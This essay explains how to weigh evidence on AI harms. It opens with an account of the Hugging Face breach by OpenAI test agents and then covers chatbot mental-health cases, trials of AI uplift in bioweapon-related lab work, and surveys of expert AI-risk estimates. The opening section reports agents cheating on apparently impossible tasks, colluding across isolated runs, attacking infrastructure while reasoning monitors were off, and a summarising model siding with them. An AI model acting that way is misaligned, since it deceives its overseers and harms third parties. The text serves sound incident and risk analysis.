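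The agents were also mistaken about how they would be scored. OpenAI's scoring system didn't check how they had obtained an answer, so they could have submitted what they had and passed. Their false belief was therefore probably one of the causes of the breach.

Both accounts of the agents' aims rely on the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, which may not fully reflect what drove them. The outside investigators had too much of it to read, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise it. About 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. The investigators found that it made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

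#### The test and the missing safeguards

Many of the tasks in the test may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Wijk and colleagues also concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But the test wasn't sufficient to cause the breach, because some agents with the same opportunity refused to take part, calling it unethical. However, of 533 agents in contact with one another while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it.

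OpenAI also blames gaps in its own safeguards. It had not applied the protections it gives customers, and its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. In a later experiment, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by as much as a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the estimate is for the system in use in August, which may have benefited from hindsight. Staff had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings.

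The table sets out what would probably have changed without each condition. The middle column is inference, since nobody can repeat the event.

| Condition | Probable result without it | Did the outside investigators examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no legitimate solution | Far fewer agents would have looked for ways to cheat | Yes |
| A tendency to cheat, strengthened in training | Agents would have stopped or reported the problem | The behaviour, but not its origin in training |
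| Communication between agents meant to work alone | Fewer discoveries would have spread, and the attack would have been smaller | Yes |
| Missing safeguards and monitoring | Staff could have stopped the test before the breach | No |
| Warnings that went no further | OpenAI might have tightened its controls before July | No |
| Weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems | The agents would have failed or tried elsewhere | Only as part of the timeline |

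Several of these conditions may have been necessary at once. If four were, removing any one would have prevented the whole breach, so each accounts for 100% of the harm and the shares add up to 400%. There is therefore no sensible answer to which one was "the" cause or what percentage each contributed. Another recurring error is to name one cause when several were necessary, which can leave the others unrepaired. The breach also required weaknesses at Hugging Face, but the fact that they were necessary doesn't make the victim responsible.

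#### Who told the story

A third error is relying on the account of a party with a stake in the outcome, which is hard to avoid when that party holds the records. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could examine and was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators examined whether the test itself had contributed, a reasonable question that OpenAI had asked them to add, but the agreed terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training.

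The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and said where important redactions remained. Their findings on the agents' aims and cooperation therefore deserve considerable weight. OpenAI's admission that it missed early signs is also fairly credible, because it damages the company. OpenAI also claims that the protections in its products would have greatly reduced the danger, but this claim favors the company and outsiders have not tested it yet.

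According to The Decoder, METR says a root-cause investigation should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, but Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company found that a related kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and says this may have helped cause the behaviour. OpenAI had paused some training before either report appeared.

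### Mental health crises and chatbots

Press reports and lawsuits describe people who became delusional or took their own lives after long conversations with chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had been having such thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. But an earlier vulnerability doesn't rule out a contribution from the chatbot, because a crisis may occur only when both are present.

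A collection of such reports, called a case series, has no comparison group. It can alert doctors to a harm nobody was looking for and suggest how the harm comes about, for example when a chatbot agrees with a false belief instead of questioning it. Chat records make these cases unusually detailed. They can show whether a delusion appeared before the conversations or developed during them, and whether the chatbot suggested seeking help. If someone recovers after giving up the chatbot and relapses after returning to it, the case for a causal link is stronger, though treatment or chance may still explain the change.

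No case series, long or short, can show how often the harm occurs or whether chatbots make it more common. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year, and that 100 million people use a chatbot. Even if the chatbot has no effect, 20,000 of its users will have a first episode that year, and reporters could find hundreds of true and distressing stories among them. If the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, the 2,000 extra cases would be almost impossible to pick out from individual reports.

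A count of users in distress doesn't show how many would have been unwell without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With hundreds of millions of users, that is several hundred thousand people, but some of them may have used the chatbot heavily because they were already unwell, sleepless or alone.

Researchers could estimate the chatbot's effect by using a comparison group. Suppose they find 30 first episodes a year per 100,000 heavy users, and 20 per 100,000 among people of the same age and medical history who rarely use chatbots. If nothing else separates the groups, heavy use accounts for 10 of the 30, or a third. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to the harm. On these figures alone, every heavy user's claim would fail this test, even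 though a third of the cases would not have happened without the chatbot. A claimant would need evidence from her own history, such as her chat records, to show that her case was one of them. The calculation misses people who would have fallen ill eventually but did so sooner because of the chatbot.

Researchers can reduce the problem of prior illness by comparing each patient with herself. They would check whether she used the chatbot more in the weeks before the crisis than in an earlier period, although early symptoms could also increase her use. They would learn more from a change to the chatbot that reached some users earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their health. If crises fell only among users who had received a less flattering version, the older version probably contributed to them. Such a study would need company usage logs linked to medical records, with strict privacy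 protection. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over the records of the people involved, but not those of the many users who had no crisis, which the comparison also needs.

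## Testing whether AI adds to a danger: the case of biological weapons

No AI-enabled biological attack has happened so far, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, so researchers have no attack to study. They can still test the claim that AI helps novices towards biological weapons by splitting it into parts and testing the ones that are safe to study.

The claim depends on five conditions. AI must give accurate advice on the biology, a novice must get more from that advice than from a search engine, and she must be able to turn it into successful laboratory work. That work must bring her closer to a usable weapon, which also requires materials, equipment and a means of release. Finally, some of the people AI helps must want to carry out an attack. Researchers can test the first three conditions with exam questions, volunteers and harmless materials, but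 they can only estimate the last two. They use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with AI than with the tools they already had. Uplift is the closest an experiment can come to measuring marginal risk.

### Warnings without a comparison

The early warnings came from people who asked chatbots about dangerous biology and were alarmed by the answers. In one classroom exercise, chatbots supplied relevant information with both peaceful and harmful uses. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the human studies since 2023, notes that the exercise produced no controlled estimate of how much the chatbots helped. There was no second group using only the internet, so nobody could say how much of the information was easy to find without a chatbot.

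Expert testers still give such warnings. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

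The companies' reply is a claim about what people could do without AI, and neither side's evidence tests it. Relman can recognise a sound answer and ask a good follow-up question, which a novice often can't. But public information isn't always easy to find or understand. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between receiving a complete answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

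### Trials on paper

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI published early comparisons in 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan an attack with the internet alone or with a language model as well. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If AI had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, giving some of them GPT-4 and the internet and the others the internet alone. It found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students.

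Those models are long out of date, and developers' later trials were less reassuring. Anthropic first tested eight people in a laboratory and found no evidence of uplift. In a later controlled trial, it reported uplift of 2.53 times for its Claude Opus 4 model and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* classes the analysis of these ratios as descriptive. Without a margin of error, readers can't easily tell how much of a ratio like 2.53 is due to chance. Anthropic also reported that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with its 2026 Mythos model than with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully workable.

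Independent researchers found a larger effect on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had access to large language models (LLMs) with novices who had only the internet. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using them to full effect. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, which would mean that novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

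Scores on another test look more worrying. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a set of 322 questions about what to do when virus experiments fail. Leading experts, who each took only part of the test, averaged 22%. Novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models on their own scored 55% to 61%. Answering these questions correctly doesn't show that someone can do the laboratory work. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

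### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices with AI could do the laboratory work itself. Earlier hands-on studies had been very small or short. The non-profit Active Site ran this study with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions.

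The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without teachers or written instructions on five harmless tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The assessors did not know which group the work came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The registration and blind assessment would also have made it hard to steer the result.

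Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points. To see how far chance could have moved it, a reader can first calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance variation in the difference:

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, which here gives −8.8 to +6.1 percentage points. This formula is unreliable when so few people succeed, so Hong and colleagues used a better one, which gives −9.9 to +6.9. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about ten points to a gain of about seven. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, a gain at the top of that range would more than double it.

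### What the trial could have missed

A result is "not significant" when chance alone could easily have produced it. There may still be a real effect, because small trials often miss them. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Far fewer people did, so the trial had much less statistical power than intended. The researchers later estimated its power if AI doubled or tripled the odds of success. The table shows the success rates those increases would produce, starting from the internet group's 6.6%.

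| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 90%, as planned |
| 6.6% | 17.4% (triple the odds) | About 73% |
| 6.6% | 12.3% (double the odds) | About 36% |

If AI had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing the effect. Under the formula used to plan the trial, a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* cautions that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

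The trial does provide evidence against a large absolute gain. Experts and superforecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and that 15-point gap is well outside the trial's interval for the difference. But their forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the forecasters could have been right about the ratio and wrong only about how hard the tasks were. A newspaper could accurately report that AI "provided no significant uplift", but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that researchers had ruled out a doubling.

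### The estimate made afterwards

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under its assumptions, the model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. The main result's interval happens to have the same upper limit, but it is for completing all three core tasks rather than a typical single task.

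The estimate is weak evidence of an effect. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. Choosing among several reasonable analyses at that stage makes people more likely to find one that shows a pattern, even when they act in good faith. Hong and colleagues tried other models and got similar overall estimates, which helps, but all of them used the same participants.

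The model also assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. It estimates that AI raised the chance of success on the three core tasks together by about a third, although fewer people in the AI group completed them. The estimate is higher than the raw result because the model draws on other tasks where the AI group did better. Using those tasks is sensible if AI helps in much the same way throughout, but misleading if it helps with some tasks and hinders others.

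Other results also favour AI, but less strongly than they first appear. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked stages, but someone who reaches a late stage has usually passed the earlier ones, so the stages are not independent evidence. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and significant (p = 0.025). But with five tasks, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one will show a "significant" result even if AI has no effect. A small benefit still seems more likely than none. A new trial that registered the combined analysis in advance would test this much better.

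### Why AI helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain by doing a job and can't easily write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. People who used AI more did not do significantly better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

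Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation: the models often gave bad advice. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reread the conversations and laboratory notebooks from a core task that began with planning on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had taken a workable plan into the laboratory, although the original researchers had counted 56 as passing a key planning step. Twelve of the 56 completed the task, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was as high as 41%. The original count gave a rate of 21%, which made practical skill seem to be the main obstacle.

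This weakens the argument that practical skill alone protected against uplift. But Rodriguez and colleagues accept that people with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway, and that those with good plans may have been more capable. In the internet group, 14 people completed the same task without AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If so, a new trial might find more uplift. But this prediction infers how people will perform from tests of models, and the 2025 trial cast doubt on that kind of inference. One of the trial's researchers recalled in an account published by METR (2026) that, before the trial began, an OpenAI model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

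### From the trial to a real attack

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were current in mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. According to METR, a trial like this takes four people more than a year, so developers will probably have replaced the models it tested by the time the results appear.

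The participants also differed from likely attackers. They were paid by the hour, and most were undergraduates. They could not study the tasks outside their sessions or ask another person for help. A determined attacker could practise for years and recruit others, although she would have to work in secret and get past the safeguards on public models. She might also be a trained biologist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI could help unskilled people and could also help experts cause destruction on a larger scale. The 2025 trial tested only novices, so it can't show how much AI would help someone who already has the practical skills.

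The tasks covered only some of the steps in making and using a weapon. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory, let participants work on each task separately and simplified some of the tasks. Nobody had to obtain dangerous materials or release anything. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that every step has to succeed. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is about 0.8%. She argues that help with a few steps would leave the overall chance extremely low.

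Her conclusion depends on how many steps AI can help with. If AI multiplied the chance of success at one of the seven steps by 1.42, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%. If it did so at all seven, the overall chance would be about 9%, nearly 12 times the original. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real chances, but they show that we can't infer the effect on the danger directly from a modest effect on one task.

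The chance of an attack also depends on how many people attempt one. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do seldom have the expertise. If AI gave it to them, the number of capable attackers could rise sharply from a very low base. No laboratory trial can measure how many people have the motive.

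In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a judgement about a hypothetical result, but a doubling would make sense if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and all of them became five times as likely to succeed.

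### Two readings of the evidence

Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that governments and companies should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. They say that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results without AI give this view some support. More than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at one core task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it seemed to depend on skills usually learned from a mentor. The gains on paper and the mistakes that newer models no longer make are further reasons to worry about the next generation of AI.

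Olvera draws the opposite conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge*. She says that published instructions have existed for decades and that biologists learn the rest through apprenticeship and repeated failure. If she is right, faster access to instructions removes an obstacle, but not the main one. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The low completion rate in both groups supports this view, even though one task was easier than expected.

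The two sides disagree about which steps would stop a real attacker and how much weight to give a result from models now more than a year old. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that mid-2025 AI turned novices into competent virus-makers within eight weeks, but not to rule out that AI doubled a small success rate. It provides very little information about AI's effect on trained biologists or about the models of 2026.

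A larger trial with current models would test the alarmed reading directly, especially if it included people with some training. If AI still made little difference with several hundred participants, Jia and colleagues would have less reason to expect newer models to overcome inexperience. If completion rates rose sharply, Olvera would have to argue that the remaining steps are hard enough to keep the danger low. Researchers could begin soon after a new model appears by reusing the harmless tasks and registered analysis from 2025.

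## Collecting and combining experts' estimates

A laboratory trial can measure how much AI helps novices, but not how many people will attempt an attack or whether a future AI system will escape human control. On such questions, decision-makers often have to rely mainly on experts' judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining that judgement, usually as probabilities.

### From a question to a set of estimates

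The organiser starts by choosing the experts, which is hard because no single profession covers a claim such as "AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100". Engineers know more about how fast AI is improving, while epidemiologists and military planners know more about what could kill so many people. People who work on a risk full-time also tend to have thought it serious before they started. One remedy is to add superforecasters, who usually know less about the technology, and to report each group's estimates separately.

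A question put to experts, like a crux, needs a precise event, a deadline and any conditions. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) credits this approach to Philip Tetlock, who found that many expert forecasters were too vague to be held to account. Harford adds that waiting for the deadline is not a satisfactory test of a prediction that everyone will die.

Small changes in wording can shift experts' estimates by decades. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), their answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. The two events sound almost identical, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

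Each expert then answers privately and gives reasons. The reasons show who has misread the question and let the others look for mistakes in an argument instead of haggling over a number. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites, participants discuss their first answers and then estimate again in private. In a Delphi study, participants answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Private final answers make it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the others. Discussion can correct errors, but it can also produce agreement without new evidence. Sometimes it changes very little, as in the adversarial collaboration of 2023.

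### Combining five estimates

Suppose five experts put the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.2%, and the median, or middle answer, is 5%. A third method uses odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The organiser multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability:

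(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042, and 0.042 ÷ 1.042 ≈ 4.0%

This is the geometric mean of odds. A newspaper could correctly report a risk of either 15% or 4% from the same five experts' answers. The table shows how each figure changes when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Method | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% |
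|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 6.1% | 1.0% |

The mean is defensible if each expert relies on a different account of the world and each account is equally likely to be right, because the overall chance is then the average of the chances under the five accounts. But the most worried expert's estimate makes up about two-thirds of the sum, so the organiser needs good grounds for giving it the same weight as the others.

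The median suits large surveys, where some people answer carelessly and nobody can question them all, but it can jump when opinion is divided. If the middle estimate is 5% and the next one up is 20%, replacing the expert who said 5% with one who said 20% would quadruple the median.

The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose members know different things, because evidence multiplies odds. If a discovery doubled every expert's odds, the combined odds would also double, which isn't true of averaging probabilities. But the method is sensitive to tiny numbers, and a single answer of zero makes the combined figure zero, whatever the other experts answer.

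In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that simple means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and calculates a risk of about 1.6% from out-of-control AI. In a forum discussion of the essay, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for using simple means. That argument seems stronger for someone weighing expected harm, because a one-in-five chance that the most worried expert is right matters a great deal even if the typical expert is not worried.

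None of these formulas can remove an error that all the estimates share. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers that 241 models from 33 developers gave to a survey question about extinction. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. But the models had probably learned from the same published polls, so their agreement adds little to those polls. Human experts who read the same essays and attend the same conferences have a milder form of this problem.

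### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. About half of its 169 forecasters were superforecasters and the rest were experts, including about 30 on AI. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which people earn a better score by predicting what the other participants will say. The hope is that careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, so that the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to work out the right one. But if the other participants share a mistake, a forecaster scores better by making it too.

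Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives these median estimates. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
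| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate, because the superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting one another's estimates, and they are a small social group who had spent years discussing forecasts together.

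### Surveys of researchers and safety leaders

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and published the latest results in September 2026. For that survey, it invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading outlets in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median in 2023 was 5%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

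Only about one in ten people replied. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to put the risk at 10% or higher, the true share would be about 28% rather than 51%. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether, within each group, worried people were more likely to reply than calm ones. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which discusses the 2023 round, objects to the framing of the extinction question. The latest answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

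Despite the 10% figure, AI researchers disagree about what to do, and few name extinction as their main worry. When asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when asked an open-ended question. Someone can believe there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here.

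The people most concerned about the risk give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organisers acknowledged that the group probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated work. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another didn't count a future without today's kind of humans as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

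### The 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median answers.

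| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | About 67% |

Turning these answers into an overall forecast also requires a probability for each scenario. If someone gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and treated the slow one as the only alternative, her estimate for 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Faster progress isn't necessarily the cause of the fivefold difference between the scenarios, because a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, which could raise the risk on their own.

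The two-thirds figure is the median share of catastrophic risk that experts attributed to AI. The institute calculated each expert's share by dividing their estimate for AI catastrophes by their estimate for catastrophes from any cause. Removing AI would not necessarily remove two-thirds of the danger. Some forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with other threats that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, so their estimates may include wars or epidemics that could have happened anyway. Others gave AI a smaller share because they saw those threats as serious in their own right.

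The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried than experts about these smaller disasters.

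### Small polls and shifting headlines

Several news outlets ran their own polls in the autumn of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. These answers can't be converted into probabilities, because one person may call a 2% risk plausible while another may use the word only for risks of 40% or more.

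In the same poll, 39% wanted frontier development to slow down and 16% wanted a temporary halt. Playtech's headline said almost 40% were calling for a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Both statements are accurate. Nothing suggests that the 103 respondents were a random sample, and even if they were, the 39% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

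The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others called it low, and some said that nobody knew enough to make an estimate. Those refusals are informative, but an average leaves them out and reflects only the views of people confident enough to give a number.

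Who is asked can matter more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, an audience at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The researchers in that survey had given 5%. People who choose to spend an evening on existential risk are unusual, but the question was also different, because it referred to "unimpeded" development and asked people to pick from ranges instead of writing a number.

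### Why the figures can't be compared directly

The main results differ in almost every respect that matters.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Condition | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | None | 88 superforecasters; 29 AI experts | 0.38%; 3% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | None | Published AI researchers | 10% |
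| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None | 59 people at one meeting | 25% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | AI experts | 2%; 10% |

The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend, because they come from different groups answering different questions. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, which is higher than the 2026 panel's estimate even for rapid progress, but the two groups contained different people. Questions that include disempowerment also count futures in which everyone survives. The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so its answers can include events centuries away.

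Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave a chance above 10% of human extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed Irving for a series whose participants it recruited through its own contacts. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's admission that its interviewees were not representative.

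News coverage can also change an estimate's deadline. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which means by 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", and The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put the shorter deadline in its headline. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would mean a risk of about 4% by the end of 2030.

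Even careful studies can seem to conflict. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks each a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85%. Yet the 2026 panel gave at most a 25% chance by 2031 to an event that had to cause only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

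Part of the explanation is that "catastrophic" in the Delphi study could mean a financial loss above $100 billion, with no deaths. Unemployment or environmental damage could cost that much gradually, whereas the panel was asked to imagine a particular event. The 18 risks also overlap, so one cyberattack could count under several of them. An official who read only that experts expect catastrophe within five years would probably imagine something much worse.

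### The objection that the numbers mean nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

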